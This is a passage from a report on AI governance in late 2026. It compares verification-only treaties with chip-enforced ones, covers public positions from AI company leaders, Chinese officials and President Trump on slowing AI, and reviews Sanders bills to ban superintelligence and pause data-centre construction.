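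Rapid detection keeps p close to 50%, since the other side can respond before the cheat gets far ahead. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If one side found a way to unlock its chips, the other would lose time removing its own locks. This conclusion is awkward for supporters of operating licences, especially because it comes from two of flexHEG's main developers. Verification alone is also risky, because without locks on the chips, either side could resume forbidden work immediately if the agreement collapsed. But it gives governments no new power to switch off each other's computers, so it would probably be easier to negotiate.

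### Positions in late 2026

The leading companies have started asking for limits. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Elon Musk called Amodei "right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported a slowdown.

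China's government did not welcome the proposed slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The essay had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so Chinese officials were unlikely to see its proposal as neutral.

President Trump also rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". In Aarne and Petrie's model, this amounts to believing that W is very high. That belief makes an agreement hard to sustain, even for a government that takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

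On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, so the limits would apply to models, not to chips.

Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Earlier that month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. His administration does accept strict rules about where chips go, and BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips on the same day as his speech.

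The most sweeping proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

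The bill barely covers hardware. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentions export controls only as one way for the United States to prevent superintelligence abroad. It doesn't propose a licence for chips or a safety test before their sale. The approval would apply to the AI system, so the new department could consider a model's behaviour, which a chip can't assess. The department would still need a standard for models, which doesn't yet exist. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the bill, arguing that a ban would sacrifice medical advances, productivity and lower costs.

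An earlier Sanders bill comes closer to tying chips to safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that it would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without protections of their own. Sales would then depend on the buyer's national laws, but a government could pass a strict law and fail to enforce it, and the chips would work the same way regardless.
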